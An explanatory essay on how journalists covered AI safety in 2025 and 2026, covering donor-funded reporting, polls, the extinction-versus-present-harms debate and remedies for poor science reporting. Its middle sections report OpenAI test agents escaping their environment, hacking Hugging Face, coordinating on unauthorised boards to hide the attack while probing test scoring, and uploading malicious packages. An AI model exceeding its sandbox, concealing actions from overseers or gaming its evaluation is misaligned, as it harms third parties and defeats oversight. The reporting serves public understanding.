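In autumn 2025, a Tarbell fellow at NBC News reported that OpenAI had made legal threats against nonprofits that criticised it. One of those nonprofits, the Future of Life Institute, is also a Tarbell donor. Tani (2025), in *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*, reports that OpenAI complained privately to NBC about who had paid the reporter, but not about the reporting itself. NBC then quietly added a disclosure.

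OpenAI had a point, because readers should know when a reporter's salary comes partly from somebody in the story. The institute has given about 1 percent of Tarbell's money, so its share of that salary was tiny, but it was still one of the story's subjects. The complaint doesn't show that the story was wrong or that the institute influenced it. The clearest documented effect on the coverage seems to have come from OpenAI, since NBC changed a published article after the company complained.

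The conservative Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* made a broader objection. It reviewed articles by the 2025 fellows and found that AI safety and regulation were among their most frequent subjects. It also listed stories about deepfakes, cheating and the energy used by data centres, which almost any AI reporter would cover. Without a comparison between the fellows and other AI reporters, ideally colleagues at the same desks, the review can't show that Tarbell's money made a difference.

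Donors can influence coverage even under a rule against interfering with stories, because they help decide who gets hired and which subjects get a full-time reporter. In its call for 2026 applicants, the Tarbell Center looked for people "thinking deeply about the implications of transformative artificial intelligence" and wrote that journalists can "drive engagement with specific policy proposals". Tarbell says it doesn't select fellows for their opinions, but people who find that description appealing are probably more worried about AI than the average reporter.

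Donor funding matters more when newsrooms are short of money. The Washington Examiner points out that NBC announced major layoffs a month after its Tarbell fellow arrived. If an editor can afford an AI reporter only because a donor pays, the donor has changed the coverage even if the reporter is completely independent.

Whether that change is for the worse depends on the quality of the work. Marius Hobbhahn, a founder of the outside evaluator Apollo Research, wrote that Tarbell's journalists were more likely than their senior colleagues to have read the paper they were asking about, and that their articles contained fewer factual errors (Manifund). Reporting on evaluations needs these skills. But Hobbhahn was explaining why he had recommended a $10,000 donation to Tarbell, and such reporters also interview him. Tani's own outlet, Semafor, briefly had a Tarbell fellow in 2025 but published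 none of the fellow's work. He thinks the fellows have produced real scoops, some critical of Anthropic as well as OpenAI, but he still advises editors to think twice about reporters paid by an organisation with a point of view, at a time when trust in the media is at a record low.

Independent judges are hard to find in such a small field. A media ethics specialist whom Tani asked about the fellowships declined to comment because of ties to one of the organisations involved. Newton, whose show received $480,000, has also helped judge applications for Tarbell's smaller reporting grants, according to Creative Writing News. Roose says the centre never interfered in editorial decisions when Newton's newsletter worked with it. The Verge has hosted several Tarbell fellows, and its parent company licenses articles to OpenAI, so it has financial ties to both sides of the argument.

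Some of the evidence about public opinion and news coverage comes from outlets with similar ties. Transformer, which reported on the cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol, is a Tarbell project (Civic Tech Field Guide's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*). The Argument, the magazine that polled voters about extinction, received $1 million from Open Philanthropy in 2025 for journalism about economic growth and related policies. However, its poll produced the lowest figure of four differently worded polls on extinction, whereas a donor seeking alarm would have wanted a high one.

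### Do donors shape reporting on present harms too?

Other organisations pay for reporting on the harm AI already does, and they influence the choice of subjects in much the same way. The Pulitzer Center offers reporters up to $25,000 over ten months to investigate AI in policing, health care, hiring, welfare and surveillance (Otoibhi, in *Pulitzer Center opens applications for AI Accountability Fellowships*). Its executive editor has stressed the effects on "marginalized and vulnerable communities" (Reporters Committee). Tech Policy Press, which covers technology and democracy, chose ten fellows for 2026 from more than 2,200 applicants (Jahangir and Hendrix (2026), in *Tech Policy Press Announces 2026 Fellows*).

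| Who pays | Amount | What the money is for |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, through the American Journalism Project | $5 million, plus $3 million in credits, over two years from 2026 | Local news |
| OpenAI and Microsoft, through the Lenfest Institute | Up to $10 million, half in credits, from 2024 | AI projects in local newsrooms |
| Tarbell Center | At least $10 million by the end of 2027, besides its fellowships | Reporting on AI |
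| Pulitzer Center | Up to $25,000 per fellow | Reporting on AI in policing, health care, hiring, welfare and surveillance |

The objection that Tarbell steers reporters towards its donors' concerns also applies to the Pulitzer Center. A reporter whom the Pulitzer Center pays to investigate a welfare algorithm won't be reading system cards that month, and a Tarbell fellow investigating OpenAI won't be looking into welfare. But readers can check a story about a wrongly refused benefit more easily than a claim about what future AI systems might do, because the refusal has a victim whom a reporter can interview and an official who has to answer for it.

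## Did the heavy coverage of September 2026 improve understanding?

There is no good evidence that the coverage improved understanding, because nobody seems to have tested what people knew about AI safety research before and after it. In September 2026 a researcher's resignation put the risk of human extinction from AI on television news, and most Americans followed at least part of the story. Their opinion of AI barely changed, but that doesn't show whether they learned anything.

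### What happened between July and September?

The coverage followed a break-in at Hugging Face, the company that hosts AI models, and two months of news about it.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses a breach of its systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI traces the breach to its own agents |
| 26 August | OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, publish reports on it |
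| 8 September | Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic in a post on X |
| 12 September | Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, publishes an essay calling for slower development |

OpenAI had been testing its agents' hacking skills in an environment that should have been closed. The agents got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face. The attack at first seemed to involve only a handful of agents. According to The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, the August reports showed that about 1,200 agents had exchanged tens of thousands of messages on boards they had set up without permission, where they planned the attack and tried to cover it up. METR found that about 700 of them joined the attack itself.

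The science writer Philip Ball thinks much of the coverage let OpenAI off lightly. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, Ball (2026) cites the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who pointed out that OpenAI had turned off the safeguards that normally prevent hacking and had accidentally left the agents a route to the internet. Ball adds that the AI was never out of control, since its operators could have switched it off if they had been paying attention. But neither company knew about the attack at first, so the operators didn't know they needed to switch it off.

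Commentators continued to disagree about what the agents had been trying to do. In an October interview, *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State (w/ Jill Lepore)*, Hedges said that the swarm had developed its own goals. A reporter answering readers' questions in Formosa Deportiva's *Your AI doomsday questions answered* wrote that it was trying to pass a test, as it had been told to. METR's finding fits neither account very well. The agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test's scoring worked. This aim was closely related to the task, but nobody had told them to break into another company to achieve it.

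Other incidents came out in the same weeks. One involved RubyGems, a widely used software repository, where researchers said that OpenAI's agents had uploaded about 2,000 malicious packages and tried to steal credentials. According to The Nation, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had been there but called their actions benign. Readers following the subject had to keep several similar stories apart.

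### Did the resignation get more attention than the technical reports?

It probably did, though no one seems to have published a count of the stories about each. Coxon, who was 27 and had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, wrote in a post that AI's developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before 2030. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported more than 110 million views the next day, and Understanding AI's *How a single tweet transformed the AI safety debate* reported more than 170 million the following week. Science and Culture gave a much lower figure, 25 million, three days after the post, probably because it used an early count.

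X can count the same person's views several times, and a view doesn't show that anyone read to the end. Even so, Coxon's post had far more views than earlier ones. In *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) compares it with the posts in which Jan Leike left OpenAI in 2024 (6.1 million views) and Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026 (about 1 million in two days). Both had also complained about safety, and Leike was far better known than Coxon.

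Coxon began giving interviews on the day he posted, according to Fortune (2026). He appeared on CNN, CBS and Fox News, the singer Sheryl Crow urged her followers to take him seriously, and the gossip site TMZ asked the actor Matt Damon about human extinction. Nobody who wrote the August reports, the main one of which was 91 pages long, seems to have received similar attention. In a discussion of the resignation carried by TPT, a public television station in Minnesota, a reporter summed up the Hugging Face attack as hundreds of agents working together to hack the company. That is accurate, but it leaves out the test, the missing safeguards and the route to the internet.

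Although the reports and the resignation competed for attention, they may also have helped each other reach readers. Fortune suggests that Coxon's post spread so far partly because the Hugging Face attack had already made people anxious. The Nation used the resignation as an occasion to explain the August reports at some length. If many outlets did the same, the resignation may have introduced the reports to people who would otherwise never have read about them.

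Lichtenberg thinks the audience had changed more than the argument. Polls showed that most Americans turned against new data centres in February and March 2026, so by September many people were ready to believe bad news about the industry. He also cites the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who coined the term "availability cascade" for a belief that seems more and more plausible simply because people keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the 170 million views don't show whether Coxon was right or had better evidence than Leike.

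A researcher with access to a news archive could measure the coverage by counting the stories that mention Coxon and those that mention the August reports. It would be more useful to count the Coxon stories that explained what the agents had done and under what conditions.

### Did opinions of AI change?

Opinions changed very little in the available polls. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that 39 percent of people in a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 17 to 20 September thought AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36 percent in August. This was the highest share since the pollsters began asking in March.

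But the poll of 1,277 adults had a margin of error of 3 points. The August figure also has a margin of error, so the margin on the difference between them is larger, at a little over 4 points if the two samples were about the same size. The real change could be anything from a fall of one point to a rise of seven. To detect a three-point change with any confidence, the pollsters would have needed at least 2,000 people each time. The poll also found that only 11 percent thought AI's effect was positive, while the remaining 50 percent weren't sure or didn't answer.

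At the end of September, 53 percent of respondents to a Quinnipiac University Poll expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, nearly the same result as in March. This is a weak test of the effect of the September warnings, because a person could become convinced that AI might end humanity and still expect it to be useful in daily life.

Many people had also formed their opinions before Coxon posted anything. Chapman University surveyed Americans about their fears in April, and two worries about AI reached the top ten. According to Gazzetta.gr's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους* (AI enters the ten greatest fears for the first time), 51.9 percent were afraid that AI would damage the political process and 49.7 percent that it would damage the economy. The researchers had never asked specifically about AI before, so the ranking doesn't show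 that these fears were new.

Headline writers were less careful about implying that opinion had changed. The word "now" in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) can easily mislead, because the headline was based on Politico's September poll, and one poll can't show that people used to think otherwise.

The coverage may have made AI seem more important without changing what people thought of it, as agenda-setting research would predict. Most of the September polls weren't designed to detect this effect. In June, the magazine The Argument found that 6 percent of voters put AI among their top two issues. Repeating that question in late September would have been a better test of the coverage than asking again whether AI is good or bad.

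### What happened after September?

In October AI became an issue in the midterm elections, largely through arguments about data centres. iDNES.cz's *Dvě třetiny Američanů odmítají nová datová centra* (Two thirds of Americans reject new data centres), which draws on The Washington Post, reports that the issue mattered in the races for governor of Ohio and for Senate seats in Ohio and Michigan. Some Republican candidates distanced themselves from the Trump administration's support for data centres. Opposition to data centres had begun well before the resignation, so September's coverage can't have done much to make AI an election issue.

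The October polls were gloomy, but their questions differed from those in September. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports on a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, in which 64 percent said AI was developing "too fast" and 27 percent thought the speed was about right. About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. People could have formed that view from news about Hugging Face or from films such as *The Terminator*, so the result doesn't show whether the coverage improved their understanding.

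In the ABC poll, carried by The Pulse of NH, 57 percent thought AI was bad for society, compared with 39 percent in the Reuters/Ipsos poll three weeks earlier. Half of the people in the Reuters/Ipsos poll chose neither "good" nor "bad", while almost everyone in the ABC poll chose one or the other. Most of the difference could therefore come from undecided people who had to pick a side, rather than from a change in opinion.

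In November, Max Roser of Our World in Data compared five surveys in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (2026). Wording made a large difference to the size of each group, but negative views outnumbered positive ones in every survey. In the most recent Pew Research Center survey, 52 percent were more concerned than excited about AI, 9 percent were more excited than concerned, and 37 percent chose the middle answer. The share who were more concerned was 51 percent in 2024, so the Pew series shows no visible effect from the coverage.

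Reporters had plenty of new technical material later in the autumn, including the Australian government's emails about the Medicare breach in November and the UK AI Security Institute's hacking results in December. It's not clear whether coverage fell after September. It's also unclear whether opinion had shifted by early December, because pollsters don't seem to have repeated the September questions by then.

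### How could anyone tell whether people learned something?

The closest measure of what people took in comes from the Reuters/Ipsos poll, in which 69 percent said they had followed the news of AI companies calling for a slowdown. This measures attention rather than understanding, since "followed" could mean reading the August reports or just having the television on in the background. The question was also about what companies were calling for, so someone could truthfully say yes without having heard of Hugging Face.

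One reader who wrote in to Formosa Deportiva's question-and-answer article had heard "all these reports it could kill us" but still couldn't see how it would happen. One reader can't represent the public, but this one had noticed the coverage without coming to understand the risk. The reporter who replied thought AI was unlikely to be able to change much about biological weapons yet, and didn't mention the evaluations in which developers had been unable to rule this out. The reply may have reassured the reader, but the reader still wouldn't have known that anyone had tested for this.

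Opinion polls are a poor substitute for a test of knowledge, because people can learn without changing their opinions. A woman who already thought in August that AI was bad for society might read a good account of the Hugging Face attack in September and learn that OpenAI had turned off the safeguards. She would understand the incident much better but give the pollster the same answer. Her neighbour might see one frightening headline and learn almost nothing, but change his answer from "not sure" to "bad", so the poll would show a change only in him.

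A proper test would ask the same factual questions before and after the coverage. The Rutgers survey of July 2026 could serve as the first round for general knowledge, and researchers could repeat its 12 statements to see whether the average score had risen above 48 percent. The first round on the Hugging Face attack would have had to take place in the last days of August, after the reports and before the resignation. Pollsters could have asked whether the agents had attacked a real company or a simulated one, whether OpenAI had left its usual safeguards on, and whether anyone had told the agents to do it. Asking about an invented incident as well would again show how many people were guessing.

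Interviewing the same people before and after the coverage makes small changes easier to detect, but the first interview may prompt people to look up Hugging Face. Pollsters can check for this by adding a second group whom they interview only after the coverage. If the first group does much better than the second, they probably learned something because of the first interview.

Even a clear rise in scores wouldn't show that the news had caused it, since people who follow news about AI differ from those who don't. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a survey of the audience at an event at Harvard University, shows how large such differences can be. Before the event, the audience's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or something similar was between 40 and 60 percent. In the large 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median answer to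 a similar question was 5 percent. Part of the gap may come from different wording and the two years between the surveys, but people who spend an evening at an event about AI risk are clearly not typical. Researchers can still measure whether such an audience changes its mind, but the results wouldn't show how the same talk would affect people who didn't attend. This survey also asked about views rather than facts.

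Randomly assigning people to groups would have solved the problem. Researchers could have given one group a detailed story about the August reports, another a story about Coxon's resignation and a third no story, then tested all three a week later. That would have shown which kind of coverage taught people more, at least when they read it to the end.

### Were the critics of the coverage right?

The critics were right that reporters often failed to ask for evidence. They were less convincing when they described the warnings as fiction.

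Ball makes the most specific complaint, which is about questions that nobody asked. When CNN asked Coxon how AI could lead to human extinction, he pointed to OpenAI's hacking incident. Ball thinks the interviewer should have asked whether that was all he had, because anyone could have told the same story from public information. He also objects that nobody asked Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic safety researcher who backed Coxon, how he had arrived at his estimate of a more than 10 percent chance within a decade. A reporter needs no technical training to ask either question. If Hubinger had answered that the number was his personal judgement, viewers would at least have learned not to trust it as they would a weather forecast.

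Coxon did name some dangers in his television interviews. Formosa Deportiva's *Las advertencias de extinción de la IA dominan los titulares*, a Spanish version of a Fox News column, lists hacking, persuasion and biological weapons among them. Evaluators have tested models for all three, so interviewers had a good opportunity to ask what the tests had found.

The same column, which appeared in English as Fox News' *AI extinction warnings dominate headlines after ex-Anthropic employee’s viral post* (2026), argued that the volume of coverage had fed a sense of crisis while journalists had little idea how serious the threat was. The columnist asked how reporters are supposed to know if the industry can't agree. That's a fair question about extinction, and Linehan was similarly frustrated that the coverage left readers without answers. But reporters can describe a 91-page report on something that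 has already happened without settling the argument about extinction.

Bode (2026), in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*, goes much further, accusing the press of falsely telling the public that software had gained human-level awareness and was about to kill everyone, based on chief executives' comments and one man who had spent four months at Anthropic. Bode's worry about relying on that man, Coxon, is reasonable. Bode leaves out that Coxon had three years' experience across two companies, but Coxon's post mainly reported what people in the industry believed, and neither the post nor his resignation provided new test results.

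Bode's claim about awareness is weaker. In the widely quoted parts of the post, Coxon said that AI could kill people and that companies were racing to build superintelligence, meaning systems far more capable than humans. Neither claim requires software to be conscious. Bode also calls the hacks, or at least the news cycle they set off, part of a "work of fiction", although OpenAI itself confirmed the most important hack. He was mostly right that the coverage would not produce new laws quickly. But he also wrote that nobody was slowing down, and a few days later The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

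Gary Marcus criticized Anderson Cooper of CNN, telling him that AI was not going to kill all humans by 2030. According to Science and Culture, Marcus thinks that the constant focus on such scenarios has made the situation worse, because AI is already causing harm. Amodei, whom Cooper interviewed, gave a fairly moderate answer, saying that there was some chance of things going wrong but that it wasn't very high. Viewers who heard "some chance" from Amodei, "more than 10 percent" from Hubinger and "not going to" from Marcus had little help in deciding whom to believe.

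### Does talk of extinction distract people from present harms?

Experiments suggest that reading about extinction doesn't make people worry less about the harm AI is already doing. They can't show whether coverage of extinction takes newspaper space or lawmakers' time away from present harms.

In September, many critics claimed that talk of AI doomsday distracts from the harms AI already causes. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, argued that people offered a choice between apocalypse and redemption are being asked to ignore data centres and AI weapons. Truthdig's *Discipline and Punish* (2026) claimed that the threat of apocalypse misdirects both opposition and regulation. The argument is older than current AI agents. *Big bang, low bar*, an article on how the public debates risk, quotes a 2023 *Nature* editorial that urged people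 to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested how such talk affects individuals. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people in total, most of them American and 1,500 British. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that the headlines would differ in topic but not in style.

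Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely the harms were within ten years and how large their impact would be. If the distraction claim were true, people who had read about extinction should have rated immediate harms lower than the control group did.

| Rating | Study | Effect of extinction headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | 1 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
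| | 3 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | 1 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | 3 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | 2 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | 2 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so three or four would probably meet that threshold by chance even if the headlines had no effect. They adjusted the p-values to allow for this.

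The extinction headlines made people somewhat more likely to think AI capable of catastrophe, though the effect was weaker when Hoes and Gilardi used a ten-point scale. Of the other results, only one fit the distraction claim. In the second study, the perceived impact of immediate harms fell by 0.42 points, which narrowly missed significance. The fall didn't reappear in the third study, which was larger and designed partly to check the earlier results. Throughout the third study, participants thought AI more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and thought the immediate harms more likely.

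The experiments are good evidence about the effect of a few headlines, but September's coverage lasted for weeks and included television interviews, worried senators and friends sharing the same post. The participants also had both kinds of harm in front of them when they gave their ratings. In ordinary life, someone who spends a lunch break reading about extinction may never get to the article about a biased hiring system, but could still tell a pollster that bias was a serious problem.

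The October polls don't suggest that people forgot about present harms. After weeks of talk about extinction, far more people in the ABC poll saw a high risk of hacking or job losses than of extinction. Data centres, one of Lennard's two examples of what people were being asked to ignore, became a campaign issue in several states.

Critics such as Truthdig are mainly concerned with regulation, which these experiments and polls don't measure. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* also notes that Hoes and Gilardi's results don't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. A minister who spends a year on a treaty about superintelligence has less time to work on fraud, even if voters are worried about both.

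*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) sets out several steps needed to show that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms by creating hype and investment. One is to show that the talk caused the hype, since ChatGPT could have caused both. Another is to show that more investment leads people to neglect present harms, since it might equally lead them to look harder at those harms. According to the paper, however, technology executives who oppose regulation while promising to regulate themselves could distract from current problems.

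The political response to September reflected both sides of the argument. Senator Bernie Sanders was working on a bill to pause AI development, which addressed future dangers. Senator Richard Blumenthal wrote to OpenAI's Sam Altman demanding answers about the Hugging Face attack, which had already happened, and Marcus welcomed the letter as a constructive step. The House of Representatives was in recess until November, so for most of the autumn it couldn't pass a law about either kind of harm.

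## What can journalists and researchers do to close the gap, and does it work?

The best-tested remedy, and one of the easiest, is for researchers to put the conditions of a test into their own headline and summary, because reporters tend to copy them. Specialist reporters probably help too. The evidence for the other remedies is mostly experience and common sense, and none of them does much for people who avoid the news. Much of the stronger evidence comes from health and climate news, which researchers have studied for longer than AI news.

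### Do specialist reporters write better stories?

Health news seems to be better when specialist reporters write it. Wilson and colleagues (2010), in *Does It Matter Who Writes Medical News Stories?*, compared reviewers' ratings of Australian medical news and found that stories by specialist health reporters scored higher on average. The reviewers checked, for example, whether a story gave the size of a benefit and mentioned possible harms. But a newspaper that can afford a specialist can probably also afford better editors, who may account for some of the difference.

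For AI, the evidence on what works is mostly personal accounts. Garance Burke, an investigative reporter, led the Associated Press's work on guidance for covering AI. She told the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford University, that a fellowship at Stanford in 2020 gave her time to take programming classes and think about how AI models work. Few newsrooms can spare a reporter for the length of such a fellowship.

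Burke doesn't think reporters need to be engineers. She suggests asking how well a system performs, who makes money from it and whom it might hurt, and talking to people who audit such systems or have misgivings about one they helped to deploy. Reporters can also look for government contracts and run their own experiments on publicly available models. This is good advice for investigating a welfare algorithm, but it's less useful for covering an evaluation of an unreleased model, which a reporter can't repeat and which may have no public paperwork. In that case, the reporter depends more on being able to read the technical report.

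A short course on evaluations might teach general reporters most of what they need. Researchers could test this by giving trained and untrained reporters the same system card and a four-hour deadline, then asking the evaluators to count the errors in the stories. This would also be a fairer test of the claim by Apollo's founder that Tarbell's fellows make fewer mistakes.

### Can experts brief reporters in time?

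The best-known briefing service for science reporters is the Science Media Centre in London, which opened in 2002 after public rows over genetically modified crops and the MMR vaccine. When a science story breaks, it sends reporters comments from scientists who know the subject, and it holds press briefings on difficult topics. The same help would be useful to a reporter who has one afternoon to write about a long AI system card.

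Some organisations already brief journalists about AI, though too slowly to help much on launch day. At a 2023 conference, the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor urged science writers to look out for data leakage, according to the Council for the Advancement of Science Writing's *Researcher encourages journalists to understand varied risks posed by uses of AI*. Leakage happens when a model's training data contain information about the test, which makes the model look better than it is. A working group of more than 15 researchers, journalists and technologists at the Center for News, Technology & Innovation (CNTI) summarises studies for reporters every quarter, starting with CNTI's *AI literacy & communication* (2025).

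The main objection to briefing services is that whoever runs one chooses the experts. In *Selling Science?* (2013), Williams and Gajevic examined British coverage of a dispute over research on embryos that combined human and animal material. They argued that an organised publicity campaign involving the Science Media Centre helped the research's supporters dominate the news. This problem would be harder for an AI service, because many of the people who understand the most advanced models work for the companies that sell them. The service would need to list each expert's employer and funding, and include experts who disagree with one another. The Science Media Centre takes money from companies as well as from universities and charities, which would be a poor arrangement for a service that comments on AI developers.

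Counting the stories that quote a centre's experts is much easier than finding out whether those stories are more accurate or whether readers learn more from them.

### Does newsroom guidance help?

In August 2023, the Associated Press published its first guidance on covering AI, along with ten key terms, which Meir lists in *AI guidance, terms added to AP Stylebook*. Many newsrooms follow the AP's stylebook, so a change there can affect far more stories than a training course can. The AP Stylebook's *AI* guide tells reporters to avoid attributing human characteristics to AI, to be wary of "so-called breakthroughs" and not to use the abbreviation LLM outside technical contexts.

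The advice on vocabulary is well founded, since only about a third of Americans can say what LLM stands for. The advice against human-like language has less evidence behind it. When Hou and colleagues changed such wording in explanatory articles, it made little or no difference to most of the opinions they measured. The AP is still right that software has no feelings, and accuracy is reason enough to follow its rule. But if an editor has time for only one correction, restoring the word "simulated" where a story has left it out is more important than replacing "thinks".

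Kapoor and his Princeton colleague Arvind Narayanan wrote a longer list of things to avoid, *A checklist of eighteen pitfalls in AI journalism* (2022). It covers misleading comparisons with humans, exaggerated claims, reliance on people with something to sell, and failure to mention limitations. In a companion post, *Eighteen pitfalls to beware of in AI journalism*, they explain that they compiled the list from more than 50 articles in five outlets. One was a 2019 New York Times feature about Bakpax, a program for marking schoolwork that shut down in 2022. They found 19 problems in the article, including that it relied almost entirely on company spokespeople.

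Several of the pitfalls apply directly to safety research, such as giving a performance figure without its conditions, leaving the limitations until the end, and treating a company's researchers as neutral. Kapoor made similar points in a later guide with two journalists. According to CITP, Princeton's centre for technology policy, the AI researcher Abeba Birhane told them for the guide that reporters who repeat whatever a model's producer says become "a PR machine themselves".

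The first pitfall on the list is describing AI systems as acting without human supervision, or implying that they soon might. That advice was sensible in September 2022 but is now outdated, because a reporter who followed it strictly in 2026 couldn't have described what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face. The AP has moved in the other direction. *AP Stylebook expands artificial intelligence entry* (Roush, 2026) reports that the new edition defines an AI agent as a system designed to act autonomously for a person or institution, and advises reporters to explain what the particular agent is for.

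The checklist was also a response to hype about AI's benefits. Most of it works just as well for hype about AI's dangers, because "this model is too dangerous to release" is a claim about what a product can do, often from the company that makes it.

Kapoor and Narayanan showed that these mistakes appear in leading outlets, but they didn't set out to measure how common they are or whether reporters who use the checklist make fewer of them. Researchers could start by comparing an outlet's stories from the year before it adopted the checklist with those from the year after, ideally using a similar outlet that didn't adopt it as a control.

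### Can researchers fix the problem at the source?

Journalists and researchers can close the gap to some extent, at least in health research. In *Claims of causality in health news*, Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019) ran a randomised trial with 312 press releases from nine press offices. They edited some so that the headline and main claim matched the strength of the evidence, added an explicit caution about cause and effect to others, did both to a third group and left the rest unchanged.

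Editing the claims made the news slightly more accurate. Headlines matched the evidence in 56 percent of stories based on press releases assigned to be edited this way, compared with 52 percent of stories based on the others. The effect was small partly because press offices didn't always publish the version they had been assigned. When Adams and colleagues sorted the press releases by what they actually said, the figures were 60 and 32 percent, though that comparison isn't randomized. More careful claims didn't reduce coverage, since 55 percent of press releases got into the news in either case.

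That last result matters for evaluators, who may fear that nobody will write about a finding with four conditions attached. But the trial measured whether editors ran a story, not whether anyone clicked on it.

Plain summaries can also help people who read them directly. *A summary to communicate evidence from systematic reviews to the public* (Santesso et al., 2015) tested a new format for medical research summaries with 193 people in five countries. Fifty-three percent of those who read the new version understood the treatment's benefits and harms and the quality of the evidence, compared with 18 percent of those who read the old one.

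AI evaluators already write summaries, and some are good. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, explains near the top that the institute had told the Anthropic model to attack and given it access to the network. A separate passage describes how the test differed from real life. But the summary also refers to "inference compute" and a budget of 100 million tokens, so a general reporter would still have to put it into plain language.

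### What would a good news item look like?

The following item is based on the institute's post.

> **AI model takes over simulated company network in 3 of 10 tests**
>
> An AI model has for the first time completed all 32 steps of a simulated attack on a company's computer network, the UK government's AI Security Institute reported this week. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts, after testers told it to attack and gave it access to the network. The institute estimates that the attack would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. The simulated network had no defenders and lacked security tools that many companies use, so the test doesn't show whether Mythos could break into a well-protected business.

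| Choice | Reason |
|---|---|
| "Simulated" appears in the headline and the first sentence | People who read no further still learn that no real company lost control of its network |
| "3 of 10" instead of "30 percent" | Ten attempts are too few for a precise rate; the true one could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent |
| The first sentence names the institute and calls it a government body | Readers learn that the developer didn't run this test |
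| "Testers had told it to attack" | Readers might otherwise think the model attacked on its own initiative, as in some other incidents in 2026 |
| "The institute estimates" | The 20 hours is an estimate of human performance |
| The item gives the average for another model | "22 of 32" means little without something to compare it with |
| The last sentence gives the missing defences and their consequence together | Many readers wouldn't know why missing defenders matter |
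| The item doesn't describe any of the 32 steps | The details would be more useful to an attacker than to a reader |

The most debatable choice was to leave out Mythos's failure to complete a second simulation, called Cooling Tower, which was meant to test attacks on industrial equipment. Including the failure would make the model seem less capable, but the AI Security Institute warned against reading much into it, because the model got stuck in the part of the exercise that involved ordinary computers. Explaining that would take about 40 more words. A longer article should include the failure, along with the model's 73 percent success rate on separate expert-level hacking puzzles.

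The reporter should also call the institute before publishing to ask whether the model had the safeguards that customers would get. The post doesn't specify this, and it is one of the first things a reader who runs a business would want to know.

Real headlines about the same post varied widely. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows "unprecedented" attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* stressed the danger. Quinn's *Is Mythos as Dangerous as Anthropic Claims?* began with the institute's uncertainty about well-defended systems. The Decoder's headline, *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*, mentioned the weak defences but not the simulation. A short list of key points above the article included the 3 in 10 figure and the absence of defenders. Other outlets could easily adopt such a list. It takes up little space, and a reporter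 who has to fill it in will notice when a condition is missing.

### Is it worth going back to an old story?

AI test results need follow-up coverage because they go out of date so quickly. In April, the institute reported that Mythos had failed to solve Cooling Tower. A month later, it tested a newer version, which solved Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and completed the 32-step simulation in 6 of 10, according to Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. Readers reassured by the April result would have needed to see the May story too.

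The institute also had to update its forecasts. In November 2025 it estimated that AI's hacking abilities were doubling every eight months, and by February it had shortened that to 4.7 months. Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the faster trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. A reader who remembers only the first estimate would badly underestimate how fast these abilities are growing.

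Later evidence can also make a story less alarming. In June the research organisation Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence on whether Mythos was as big an advance as Anthropic claimed. Sceptics had pointed out that GPT-5.5 did about as well on several hacking tests and had been released without causing a catastrophe. A review like this saves a reporter days of work and gives an editor a reason to return to the subject.

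Reporters can prepare for follow-up stories by listing what the first test couldn't show. In April the AI Security Institute said that it planned to use networks with active monitoring and defences in future tests. A reporter who had noted this would have known to ask about defences in December, when the institute announced that OpenAI's models had broken into a harder network that also had no one defending it.

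Money is the main obstacle. Marisa Porto, the journalism professor who regrets the lack of follow-up reporting, told Straight Arrow News that newsrooms struggle to pay for deeper work because technology companies control so much of what people see online. A cheaper option is to add a dated note to the top of the original article. Someone who finds the article through search six months later will see the newer result, though most first-day readers will not.

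### How should reporters handle disagreement among experts?

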